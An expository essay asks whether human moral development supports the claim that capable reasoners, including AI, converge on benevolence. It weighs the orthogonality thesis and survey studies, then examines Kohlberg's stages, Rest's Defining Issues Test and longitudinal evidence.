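# Does human moral development show that capable reasoners converge on benevolence?

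## The claim that better reasoners become kinder, and what it would need

Moral development is the process by which people, from infancy onwards, come to tell right from wrong and take others into account. It happens alongside the growth of reasoning. A two-year-old takes the toy she wants. By ten, she can explain why her little brother should have a turn, and she often lets him have one. Psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, people who work on artificial intelligence have asked how far better reasoning causes moral development, and whether it would do so in minds very different from ours.

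Many people hold some version of the convergence claim, which says that sufficiently capable reasoners tend to end up benevolent, whatever they start out wanting. Being benevolent means caring about the good of others for its own sake, rather than treating them well because it pays. The idea is old. In Plato's *Republic*, the philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because their education has given them knowledge of the Good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out J. L. Mackie's reading, on which that knowledge alone is enough to make them pursue the Good.

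### The everyday argument and the orthogonality thesis

The everyday argument for the claim starts with childhood. Children become less selfish during the years when they learn to reason, which includes learning to see a quarrel from the other side. Schooling seems to carry the process further. Societies that came to educate most of their members also gave up practices that earlier generations had defended, such as slavery. If each gain in understanding has improved people's character somewhat, a reasoner far above the human level should be morally better than the best people alive.

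In *Solace*, Thompson (2025) confidently argues that superintelligent machines will be kind, because "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be". Thompson, who once chaired Mensa's international committee for gifted families, cites a 1920s study in which bright nine-year-olds did as well on tests of trustworthiness and "moral stability" as ordinary fourteen-year-olds. He also cites later work in which extremely gifted Australian children scored very high on a questionnaire about moral dilemmas, and notes that the language model GPT-4 scored higher still. He attributes rare exceptions, such as the highly intelligent bomber Ted Kaczynski, to trauma, and he doubts that language models can suffer as people do. Much of his evidence consists of test scores, and he offers little to connect those scores to kindness.

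The standard opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent can use that skill to pursue any end. His best-known example is an artificial mind whose only fundamental goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. More intelligence would make it better at producing paperclips, but on Bostrom's account it need not make it want anything else.

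The two views can both be true, because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, while the convergence claim concerns how capable reasoners tend to turn out. Bostrom himself adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal might still be hard in practice. The dispute is over how reasoners tend to turn out, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined it in a March 2023 blog post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, during a year he spent working on safety at OpenAI. He grants that a paperclip maximiser could exist, much as there are people with IQs of 180 who care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. Anyone who accepts orthogonality in its practical form, he writes, "can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". Aaronson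 does regard them that way, and he thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, by widening their empathy and helping to end slavery and emancipate women.

He also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of orthogonality, since the more moral side drew the better scientists and won. This is weaker evidence than the point about education. Persecution drove many of those scientists to the Allies, so their move doesn't show that their intelligence had made them good.

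A more philosophical version of the claim does not rely on evidence about children or schools. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog (2023) starts from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a vastly intelligent reasoner would discover those facts as it discovers mathematical ones, see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and change its aims accordingly. The blogger gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell replied that intelligence may bring coherence without wisdom, and philosophers have developed other answers. On the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, one reader responded to Aaronson's remark about education by saying they had never realised that academics believed college made students more ethical,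 and that this "seems like a hypothesis worth testing".

### How common the expectation is

Few people have heard of the orthogonality thesis, but researchers can test whether they share the intuition against it. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, mainly British, and registered their plans before collecting the data. In a typical study, participants read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and were told to assume that expert tests had correctly rated his or its intelligence as extremely high or very low. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected him or it to be, on scales from 1 to 7. In a before-and-after version, participants first rated a Tom or OmegaAI of very low intelligence, then rated him or it again after reading that a pill (for Tom) or a breakthrough in machine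 learning (for OmegaAI) had made him or it far more intelligent.

The passages about intelligence contained nothing about morals. Participants still expected the more intelligent character to be more moral, whether it was Tom, the man, or OmegaAI, the machine. In the before-and-after version, the morality ratings rose 0.89 points more for OmegaAI than for Tom.

A person who calls a clever machine "more moral" may mean only that it understands moral rules better. Myers and Everett therefore ran three further studies in which they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's sense. Participants rated Tom or OmegaAI on moral competence, which covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and justifying an action. They also rated moral motivation, which covered concern to avoid harm, motivation to help others, and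 fairness. Higher intelligence raised the competence ratings most, but it raised the motivation ratings too. In the before-and-after version, ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom.

In the last study, participants rated how much the boost in intelligence itself would change each trait. On average, they expected moral motivation to increase, by about 0.9 standard deviations above "remain the same", and by a similar amount for the human and the AI. They expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Across the nine studies, ratings of danger rose in some, fell in others and stayed the same in the rest, so we can't conclude that intelligence simply reassures people.

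All this evidence is about what people believe, and it comes from volunteers who read short invented stories. It may not hold for other cultures, or for people who deal with a real system over months. People also don't admire every kind of superior mind. Myers and Everett cite experiments by Koverola and colleagues in which participants associated superhuman ability with immorality when it came from neurotechnology in a human brain. Some participants who read about OmegaAI may also have assumed that its developers would make it ethical, although the only change stated in the before-and-after stories was a breakthrough in intelligence.

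Some specialists also hold this expectation. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future is likely to be, mentions that a surprising number of people who read drafts held a strong form of it. They thought that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and become motivated to bring it about. The essay rejects that view.

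### Knowing, being moved and caring

Forethought's dictator has to both find out what is good and come to want it, and the everyday argument tends to treat these as one step. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a superintelligence finding out what is good. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence could be the best of all at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers, and still not care what it morally ought to do. Philosophers call the human counterpart an amoralist, a rational person who seems to make moral judgements but remains indifferent to them.

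A hospital visit shows the differences on a smaller scale. *Virtue ethics* (Crisp, 1998) retells a case from the philosopher Michael Stocker in which a patient thanks a friend for coming, and the friend replies that it was nothing, since morality obviously required it. Most people would find that reply chilling, even though the friend came and believed that coming was right.

Suppose Maya's friend Daniel is in hospital on a wet evening. Maya knows she ought to visit because he is alone and frightened, and he once did the same for her. She can have all this moral knowledge and still stay on the sofa. Moral motivation is the degree to which she is moved to do what she judges right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it ordinarily follows her judgement: if she became convinced that she ought to be somewhere else tonight, her motivation to visit Daniel would usually fade. But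 her reluctance to go out in the rain can also outweigh that motivation. The Encyclopedia adds that contemporary philosophers have uniformly given up the idea, which Mackie found in Plato, that grasping what morality requires overrides every contrary inclination.

Benevolence is also different. If Maya is benevolent towards Daniel, she wants him to be less frightened, and she would want it even if nobody had told her that visiting the sick was a duty. Daniel's four-year-old niece, who insists on sending him her blanket, may want the same thing without being able to give a moral argument. And Maya might visit him for a reason that involves neither duty nor concern, such as his sister being her boss.

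A nurse on the ward could not tell the dutiful Maya, the benevolent Maya and the ambitious Maya apart. Their differences show when circumstances change. If the sister takes a job elsewhere, the ambitious Maya stops coming. If another friend has already promised to sit with Daniel, Maya has no obligation to stay. The dutiful Maya can then go home with a clear conscience, but the benevolent Maya still wants to know how he slept. Real people usually have a mix of these motives, and researchers who want to separate them have to arrange such changes on purpose. The moral motivation scale in the nine studies could not distinguish duty from care, because a dutiful person and a caring person could give the same answers to its questions about helping and avoiding harm.

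The difference also affects how much an argument can change what a person does. Forethought distinguishes wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting a particular thing that one happens to think best. Someone with the first desire will change course when she changes her mind about what is best, but someone who wants only Daniel's recovery may find no fault in an argument that strangers need her more and still stay at his bedside.

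### Four links

To get from human development to benevolent machines, the convergence claim needs four links:

1. Ability improves moral reasoning.
2. Moral reasoning improves conduct.
3. Good conduct reflects benevolence.
4. The pattern carries over from humans to machines.

If one of these links fails, the argument from human development fails, although the claim might still be true on other grounds, such as those Bentham's Bulldog gives. Weak links also weaken the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that ability correlates with moral reasoning at 0.4, that moral reasoning correlates with conduct at 0.3, and that ability affects conduct by no other route. Ability then correlates with conduct at 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and differences in ability account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in conduct.

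**From ability to moral reasoning.** Moral reasoning here means the considerations a person gives or prefers when judging what is right, as scored by tests. The best-known scheme is Lawrence Kohlberg's sequence of six stages. If ability improves moral reasoning, brighter people should score higher than others of the same age and schooling, and growth in ability should come before growth in scores. The link would look doubtful if the advantage disappeared once researchers allowed for vocabulary, since the tests might then be measuring fluency. The case for convergence would also be weaker if able people used their skill to defend opposite conclusions more cleverly, since convergence requires their views to move closer together.

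**From moral reasoning to conduct.** This link requires that people who reason better about moral dilemmas also behave better. Evidence for it would be that they cheat less, help more and keep promises even against their own interests, especially when they believe no one is checking. Evidence against it would be that scores on moral reasoning tests predict little of what people do, or that professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues. The case against it would be stronger still if practice in moral argument mainly helped people find good excuses.

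**From conduct to benevolence.** Good conduct is a sign of care if it continues when reward, reputation and punishment are not at stake and follows what the other person needs. If it fades when no one is watching, prudence is the more likely explanation. The origin of the care also matters. If small children feel concern for others before they can reason about duties, reasoning may direct that concern without producing it, and a reasoner that began without any concern would have none to direct. Evidence that people come to care about strangers because an argument persuaded them would instead support the convergence claim.

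The findings about children, students and professors all concern humans, whom Bostrom describes as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. Humans share a brain design and an evolutionary history, and nearly all of them grew up in someone's care, so any link between better reasoning and kindness among them may depend on any of these. The strongest support for a more general link would come from machines that were trained in many different ways, for purposes unrelated to morality, and that treated people better as they became more capable. Good behaviour that appeared only where developers had trained for it, and vanished when they trained it away, would count against the link. A simple correlation between capability and good behaviour can't show whether capability or training is responsible. Myers and Everett note that more capable language models tend to agree better with human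 moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training.

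## How stage theories describe and measure moral reasoning

To find out whether ability improves moral reasoning, researchers need a way to tell better moral reasoning from worse. Most have used either an interview that the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began developing in the 1950s or a questionnaire that the psychologist James Rest based on Kohlberg's theory.

Kohlberg started from the work of Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who studied how children's thinking changes with age. Piaget told children about one boy who broke 15 cups while trying to help his mother, and another who broke one cup while trying to steal cookies. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) explains that younger children thought the helpful boy had done worse, because he had done more damage. From about 10 or 11, children paid more attention to what each boy had meant to do. They also stopped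 treating rules as fixed commands from adults or God, and accepted that people could change a rule if everyone agreed. These changes came at about the age when children begin to reason about abstract and hypothetical cases, which Piaget called formal operations.

Formal operations keep developing until at least 16, so Kohlberg expected moral thinking to do the same. His core sample was 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16. He also wanted to show that some kinds of moral thinking are more adequate than others, so his stages rank people's reasoning as well as describing it. The psychologist Lapsley describes the theory as Kohlberg's response to Nazism and to a social science that offered no resources for fighting genocidal ideologies.

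### The Heinz dilemma and the six stages

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He pays $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done that.

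The interviewer cares more about the person's reasons than about whether the answer is yes or no, and asks follow-up questions such as whether Heinz violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages, which are ordered ways of justifying a moral judgement. Someone reasoning at any stage can answer yes or no, as these invented answers show.

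| Stage | A reason for stealing | A reason against stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | He offered to pay first, so the police won't be very angry. | Stealing is bad. You go to jail for it. |
| 2. Self-interest and exchange | She does a lot for him, so he is better off if she lives. | Years in prison would cost him more than losing her. |
| 3. Good relationships | Anyone who loved his wife would do the same. | A decent man doesn't steal, and his family would be ashamed. |
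| 4. Social order | A husband has a duty to protect his wife, and he can accept his sentence afterwards. | If people broke the law whenever they had a good reason, there would be chaos. |
| 5. Social contract and rights | Property laws exist to serve people, and her right to live comes before them. | Citizens have agreed to change bad laws by democratic means. |
| 6. Universal principles | Even the druggist would put life first if he might turn out to be the dying woman. | Other patients may need that dose as badly, and their lives count as much as hers. |

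Kohlberg's 1971 address *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* groups the stages into three levels. At the preconventional level (stages 1 and 2), people judge an act by what will happen to them, or by the power of whoever makes the rules. At the conventional level (stages 3 and 4), they value meeting the expectations of their family, group or nation for its own sake. At the postconventional level (stages 5 and 6), they judge those expectations by principles such as rights, welfare or fairness to all.

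People at different stages can give nearly the same answer. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both say that Heinz broke the law. If the interviewer asks why that matters, the child can say only that people go to jail for it, while the adult can explain what laws do for a society. Different answers can also reflect the same stage. Kohlberg asked boys in two villages in Taiwan whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. In one village, many said he should, because her funeral would cost a lot. In the other, where funerals mattered less, boys said he needed her to cook for him. Kohlberg scored both answers at stage 2 because both value the wife's life for its usefulness to her husband.

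### How people move up

Kohlberg thought people work out the stages themselves when they find problems with their existing views, rather than following a genetic plan or learning each stage from parents and teachers. Crain imagines a man who says everyone should obey the law because society depends on it. A woman replies that Nazi Germany was well organised too. The man's way of judging laws cannot answer this objection, and he may start looking for one that explains both why order matters and why some orderly societies are bad.

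Seeing a dispute from other people's positions also helps moral reasoning develop. Children who argue over a game learn that the others want different things from it, and that they need to find terms the others will accept. In Kohlberg's account, they then reorganise their thinking so that it draws more distinctions, connects them better and applies to more people.

Kohlberg scored the answers of one interviewee, Tommy, at stage 1 when he was ten, stage 2 at thirteen and stage 3 at sixteen. At ten, Tommy said it was better to save many unimportant people than one important person, because a whole bunch of people own more furniture. At thirteen, he no longer confused the value of a life with the value of property. Asked whether a doctor should end the life of a dying woman in pain, he said that her husband could get a new wife, but it wouldn't really be the same. At sixteen, he talked about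 the special attachment between a person and their family.

Kohlberg's team also tried to produce such changes in classrooms. They had students at stage 2 argue with students at stage 3 while the teacher supported and clarified the stage 3 arguments, and then repeated the exercise one stage higher. Over four months, 35 per cent of the students moved up a stage, compared with 5 per cent in control groups. Since the teacher backed one side, some students may have followed the teacher's approval rather than the better argument. Kohlberg's partial answer drew on other experiments, which showed that children tend to prefer the highest stage they can understand, often the one just above their own. He argued that children impressed only by fine words or prestige would have chosen differently.

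Kohlberg held that logical development is necessary but not sufficient for moral development. A child who can't yet reason about hypothetical cases can't work out which laws people would agree to if they were founding a society, so stage 5 is out of reach. But a teenager who can reason this way in a science lesson may never apply it to questions of right and wrong. If Kohlberg was right, researchers should find many people whose logic is ahead of their moral reasoning and almost nobody whose moral reasoning is ahead of their logic. Tommy had an IQ of 120, but Kohlberg called him a slow developer in moral judgement. Another boy, Richard, was already at stage 4 at sixteen. Tommy's case fits the prediction, though he is only one boy and an IQ score doesn't measure Piaget's stages.

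Kohlberg's account implies that a very able reasoner could reach the top of the scale, but not that ability alone would take it there. On his account, a brilliant person who had never had to settle a quarrel on terms the other side could accept might well remain at stage 2. The account therefore gives weaker support than it may seem to for the claim that capable reasoners converge on benevolence.

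### Why a higher stage might be a better one

Kohlberg also had a philosophical reason for thinking that people improve as they move up the stages. He argued that people make moral judgements to settle conflicting claims, and that a judgement only one party could accept does not settle them. A good judgement should therefore be reversible, meaning that a person could accept it from each party's position. Kohlberg called this test "moral musical chairs".

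The druggist's insistence on his price fails this test. To apply it, he has to imagine that he might be the dying woman. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Kohlberg thought that even the druggist would then put life before property, since he wouldn't want to risk being the woman in a world that put property first. Judgements at lower stages pass the test less reliably. A stage 2 bargain may suit Heinz and ruin the druggist, and a stage 4 defence of existing law will not satisfy a minority whom that law harms. Kohlberg therefore thought that the form of reasoning at stage 6 determined the choice. In the story as he told it, which mentions no other patients, everyone who reasoned this way would agree that the wife must be saved.

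If this argument is sound, it supports convergence in moral judgement. Kohlberg thought that people's values at the first four stages depend largely on accident and culture, so one society may prize honesty and another courage in battle. He said that people at the highest stage, such as Socrates, Lincoln, Thoreau and Martin Luther King, speak much the same moral language, because few principles are comprehensive and consistent enough to satisfy the human intellect. People who began with very different values would then move closer together as they dealt with the conflicts in their views, and much of their disagreement would be due to incomplete reasoning.

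To extend this to every capable reasoner, Kohlberg would need to assume that every such reasoner wants settlements everyone can accept. People who live together usually have some need for such settlements, but Bostrom's paperclip maximiser could work out what all the parties would accept and use the answer only to predict their behaviour. Kohlberg's explanation of the stages also relies on facts about humans. Kohlberg and Power (1981), in *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage*, describe moral principles as what human nature produces when it develops under conditions that all humans share. A mind with a different nature, or one that never had to take a role in a family or a school, might develop differently.

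Many philosophers reject the argument even for humans, because they think Kohlberg built one moral philosophy into his measure. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) explain that he used Rawls's theory to define stage 6, and defined the other stages as steps towards it. A person who reasons like Rawls therefore reaches the highest stage by definition. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, also claim to treat everyone's interests impartially, and some argue that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose to maximise average well-being. Stage 6 reasoning would not be morally better just because it was more complex or came later in life. Skilful flattery isn't morally better than blunt honesty, even though it takes more perspective-taking and children learn it later.

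*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) describes the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's experience with an eleven-member American commission that wrote guidelines for research on human subjects. The commissioners could agree about particular cases but not about the abstract principles that justified their judgements. Kohlberg would have expected thoughtful people to agree on the principles. One committee is a small sample, but centuries of argument among moral philosophers have not produced agreement on principles either.

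There is also little evidence about the top of the scale. Crain reports that Kohlberg stopped scoring people at stage 6, partly because he and other researchers could not find people who consistently reasoned at that stage. Kohlberg also concluded that his dilemmas could not separate stage 6 from stage 5. Stage 6 became a theoretical stage, and scorers scored all postconventional answers as stage 5.

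### Scoring an interview

In Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, people respond to several dilemmas and trained scorers assess their answers. Kohlberg spent the last decade of his life on a scoring system, published in 1987, meant to separate the structure of a person's reasoning from its content. A scorer first notes which side a statement supports, such as the wife's life or the law, which value the speaker appeals to, and why the speaker thinks that value matters. The scorer then compares the statement with model answers for each stage. The share of answers at each stage determines the person's main stage and, if the pattern is mixed, a secondary one. Researchers who use the interview have to check that two scorers arrive at the same result.

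This method assumes that people can explain how they think. Rest and colleagues doubt this, because psychologists have found that people often report the results of their thinking accurately but not the processes behind them. They also point out that interviewees tend to echo the interviewer's theory. Kohlberg's sounded like Rawls, while those of Carol Gilligan, one of his best-known critics, sounded like feminists. Scorers also give credit only for arguments that people produce themselves, so they may underestimate people who understand a principle but can't put it into words. Rest and colleagues think this is one reason so few people score as postconventional in interviews.

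### Scoring a questionnaire

Rest's alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT), dates from the early 1970s. Kohlberg joked that getting a moral score out of a multiple-choice test was like alchemy, which is where *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) got its title. The standard early version of the test has six dilemmas, including Heinz's. For each dilemma, participants read twelve short considerations, rate the importance of each, and rank the four most important. Most of these items are fragments of an argument, so participants have to complete them using their own way of thinking.

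The P score, where P stands for "principled", uses only the rankings. A postconventional item earns 4 points if a participant ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. Other items earn nothing. Suppose a participant called Sam ranks these considerations for the Heinz dilemma, worded here in the style of the test:

| Sam's rank | Consideration | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will people go on respecting the law? | Stage 4 | 0 |
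| 2 | What principles should govern how people treat each other? | Postconventional | 3 |
| 3 | Wouldn't any loving husband do this? | Stage 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Does the law here deny someone a basic right? | Postconventional | 1 |

Sam gets 4 points for this dilemma. If he gets 7, 0, 5, 3 and 2 for the other five, his total is 21. Each of the six dilemmas has 10 points, which makes 60 in all, so his P score is 21 / 60 × 100 = 35. The highest possible P score is 95, because some dilemmas have fewer than four postconventional items. Sam also says whether Heinz should steal the drug, but his answer doesn't affect his P score.

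A newer index, N2, also uses the ratings. Its extra part measures how clearly a participant separates the most advanced items from the simplest:

N2 = P + 3 × (average rating of stage 5 and 6 items − average rating of stage 2 and 3 items) / standard deviation of those ratings

Suppose Sam rates items on a scale where 5 means most important. His ratings average 4.0 for the advanced items and 2.8 for the simple ones, and his ratings of these items have a standard deviation of 1.2. The fraction is then 1, and his N2 score is 35 + 3 = 38, before a final adjustment that puts N2 on the same scale as P. The idea came partly from a study in which dental students on an ethics course learned to favour more sophisticated considerations and also became readier to reject simplistic ones.

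Rest and his colleagues adopted N2 because it generally showed the trends they expected more strongly than P did. In four studies of ethics teaching, with 502 students in all, the matched t statistic for the change in students' scores was 13.94 with N2 and 11.20 with P. Rest and his colleagues also expected a good index to give doctoral students in moral philosophy higher scores than junior high school pupils. This is a normal way to develop a test, but when later studies find higher scores among educated people, part of the reason may be that Rest and his colleagues chose an index that would show the difference.

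Participants need the reading level of a 12- or 13-year-old to take the DIT, so researchers can't use it to track moral development through childhood. *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning* (Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues, 2019) also describes a dispute over whether the DIT mainly measures verbal ability. Researchers who want the Center for the Study of Ethical Development to score their data must now use the online version of the revised test, which has five dilemmas, according to the center's *DIT-2 Scoring Requirements*.

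### From stages to schemas

Kohlberg thought people move through the stages of moral reasoning in order, without skipping any. But he also found that only about half of most people's thinking falls at a single stage. Rest gave this mixture more weight. He thought a person uses several ways of thinking at once, and that development means using the more advanced ones more often and the simpler ones less.

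He and his colleagues therefore replaced the six stages with three schemas, general patterns that people store in memory and use to interpret new situations. The *personal interest* schema combines stages 2 and 3. People who use it consider what each person in the story stands to gain or lose, including the people they love. The *maintaining norms* schema corresponds to stage 4. Its users think about how strangers can cooperate across a whole society, and conclude that everyone should follow the same rules and respect the same authorities. People who use the *postconventional* schema, which covers stages 5 and 6, notice that a rule can apply to everyone and still favour some over others, so they judge rules by ideals they are willing to defend to the people affected.

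Rest and colleagues still consider the postconventional schema morally more advanced, but they don't tie it to Rawls. Utilitarians, communitarians and the libertarian Robert Nozick all count as postconventional. Followers of Nietzsche, who saw cooperation as a trick by which the weak hold down the strong, do not, and neither do believers who place God's commands beyond question. The measure still favours some moral views over others, but the range it favours is much wider.

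The wider definition answers much of the philosophers' objection, but it makes high scores weaker evidence of convergence. Nozick thought taxing the rich to help the poor was on a par with forced labour, and Rawls thought justice required social institutions to benefit the worst off, yet both views count as postconventional. If everyone reached the top of this scale, they would defend their ideals with reasons open to criticism, but they might still disagree about what people owe each other.

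### What a high score leaves out

The interview and the DIT measure which considerations a person gives or prefers, but not what the person does. People can even foresee that they might act against their own judgment. Kohlberg cites a national survey in which 75 per cent of American adults said it was wrong for Heinz to steal the drug, though most said they might do it.

A high score also does not show that someone is sympathetic. If Sam had ranked the husband's love for his wife first in the Heinz dilemma, he would have earned no points for it, because scorers treat affection for particular people as a stage 3 consideration. Someone who feels little for anyone could rank rights and fair procedures first throughout and score above 90. Rest and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits questions about laws and institutions better than everyday matters such as courtesy, keeping appointments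 and caring for friends, although these do more to earn someone a reputation as a good person.

The rankings also don't measure how strongly a person's principles motivate them. Sam compares considerations with one another, but never with anything he would have to give up. Maya knew she ought to visit her friend Daniel in hospital on a wet evening. She could get the same P score whether she went or stayed at home.

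## How far people converge on the highest stages

Kohlberg expected people to pass through the same stages in the same order, and to arrive at much the same principles if they got far enough. The first prediction could be true without the second, because people could take the same early steps and then stop at different points or go on in different directions. The claim that capable reasoners converge on benevolence depends on the second prediction, but most of the research tests the first.

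### Following the Chicago boys for twenty years

Kohlberg's early evidence came from comparing boys of different ages. The youngest mostly reasoned at stages 1 and 2, and older boys more often reasoned at higher stages. This comparison can't show that any particular boy went through the stages in order. To show that, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly.

The first two studies to follow people through Kohlberg's stages began with teenagers and interviewed them every three years. Most participants stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but Crain reports that some may have skipped a stage and others had moved back down. These results troubled Kohlberg, who already suspected that his scoring manual relied too much on what people said and too little on how they reasoned, so he began writing a stricter one.

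He and his colleagues Anne Colby, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman published the results in 1983. They built the new manual from interviews with seven boys in the original Chicago sample and tested it on 51 others. Researchers had interviewed the boys every three or four years over 20 years. Under the new scoring, none of the 51 skipped a stage, and only three (about 6 per cent) showed signs of moving back to an earlier one. Four other long-term studies had similar results, although in two of them a larger share moved back, up to 15 per cent.

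This is good evidence for a fixed order, but Kohlberg rewrote the manual partly because the earlier results did not fit his theory, which made a better fit likely. Testing the manual on boys whose answers were not used to write it reduces this worry, and the four other studies reduce it further. Rest and colleagues still object that researchers should judge a measure of moral reasoning by several standards, not only by how neatly people move up it.

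The stricter scoring also placed fewer people at the highest stages. Stage 4 was dominant by age 16 under the old manual, but under the new one it did not become dominant until the participants were in their twenties and thirties, and stage 5 never became very common. *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph based on the 1983 data, shows stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence, stage 3 rising and then falling, and stage 4 increasing steadily into young adulthood. Stage 5 reasoning also increases with age, but there is little of it. The graph covers young men from fairly well-off families, so a broader sample might well show even less stage 5 reasoning.

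During this work, Kohlberg dropped stage 6 from the manual for lack of clear cases, but he continued to illustrate the highest stages with people he admired. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, found six lists of moral exemplars in his collected essays. The lists contain only nine names between them, and Socrates and Martin Luther King each appear in five. Kohlberg also wrote about Joan, a 32-year-old who worked for a judge with young people in the care of the court. When Joan discussed the Heinz dilemma, she took the position of each person in turn. At work, she let a girl in her care escape to a better home in another state, gave her the bus fare, and lost her job for it.

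Joan's case suggests that at least some people reason this way and act on it. But Kohlberg picked his exemplars because he already thought they had the right principles, so their agreement can't show that moral development leads people to agree.

The interview may be part of the reason so few people score at the highest stages, since it gives credit only for arguments that participants produce themselves. More people score as postconventional on Rest's questionnaire, the DIT, so the number who reach the highest stages depends a good deal on which test researchers use.

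### Whether people recognise the order

People who don't reason at the highest stages might still be able to tell that those stages are better. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) tested this in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* with 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school pupils, most of whom were about 14 or 16 years old. Participants read a dilemma and then nine statements about what to do, adapted from Kohlberg's scoring manual. Five statements represented stages 1 to 5, and the other four represented the steps in between. All nine statements in a set argued for the same choice, such as not stealing the drug, so participants could not simply favour the side they agreed with.

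Participants sorted the statements from the most simplistic to the wisest. Boom and colleagues avoided asking which was the most moral, because the Dutch word for "moral" reminds students of old-fashioned precepts. The researchers also made the statements in each set roughly equal in length, and checked that those from higher stages did not have more complicated sentences.

Individual participants' rankings differed a lot, but Kohlberg's order fitted them best. Participants agreed most about the lowest stages and least about the highest. How far up the stages they agreed depended on how far the participants in a sample had developed. Boom and colleagues explain this by saying that people can see what is wrong with ways of thinking they have outgrown, but have trouble ranking those they have not yet reached. For example, someone who has come to think about society as a whole can see why "his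 family would be ashamed" is an incomplete reason not to steal, but may find two stage 5 arguments equally impressive.

The study therefore shows that people agree about which reasons are poor, but it can't show that they would agree about the best ones. Agreement was weakest at the highest stages, where it matters most for the convergence claim. Participants were also judging which statements sounded wise, and people can do that without being persuaded by them.

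Studies using the DIT have given mixed results. Davison, Robbins and Swanson reported in 1978 that people's ratings of its items generally followed Kohlberg's order. But their oldest participants were 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students in moral philosophy, who had chosen to study moral questions. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, repeated the analysis with 234 people in three age groups. Their oldest participants were mostly graduate students in education, many of whom worked in local schools.

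If the stages form a sequence, people's ratings of stage 2 items should correlate much more strongly with their ratings of stage 3 items than with their ratings of stage 6 items. The correlations were close, at 0.40 with stage 3 and 0.34 with stage 6. Hofmann and colleagues also placed the stages on a single scale, after splitting stage 5 into two parts. Five of the resulting six followed Kohlberg's order, but one part of stage 5 ranked below stage 2. The oldest participants scored no higher on this scale than the youngest. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence of an order, but they blamed the questionnaire rather than Kohlberg's theory.

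A later analysis favoured the questionnaire. *Stages of moral judgment development* applied a statistical model to 55,319 completed tests and found that the order of the stages fitted well, although a given stage was harder in some stories than in others. This result counts for more than the earlier one, which came from 234 people.

Dawson's 2002 study, which Snarey and Samuelson cite in support of the stages, covers more of the lifespan. Dawson pooled four data sets that different teams had collected over 30 years. The pooled data confirmed that people acquire the stages in order, and pointed to an extra stage between 3 and 4. Moral stage had a curved relationship with age but a linear one with education, so later schooling went with about as large a gain as earlier schooling. This is some reason to think that people could develop further if they kept learning, but not that they would end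 up with the same principles.

### What small children already know

Kohlberg thought that young children confuse morality with convention and judge an act by whether authorities allow it. The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued instead that children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones from an early age. A researcher can test this by asking a child whether hitting is wrong in a place that has no rule against it and where the adults say it is fine.

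Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, report that children of three or four typically say that hitting would still be wrong there. The children explain that hitting causes harm, which is not a stage 1 reason.

Rest and colleagues reply that people do move from conventional to postconventional thinking, rather than having two separate ways of thinking from the start. But their evidence doesn't cover four-year-olds. Kohlberg and Turiel may also have been studying different abilities. A child asked about hitting has only one victim to consider. In the Heinz dilemma, a life conflicts with a law and with another man's property, and a child who understands that harm is bad may still have no good way to decide between them.

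Dahl and Srinivasan describe much of later development as getting better at weighing such considerations. As children grow older, they seem to become more willing to accept that it is sometimes all right to share unequally or not to help someone in need, so this development doesn't always make them more demanding.

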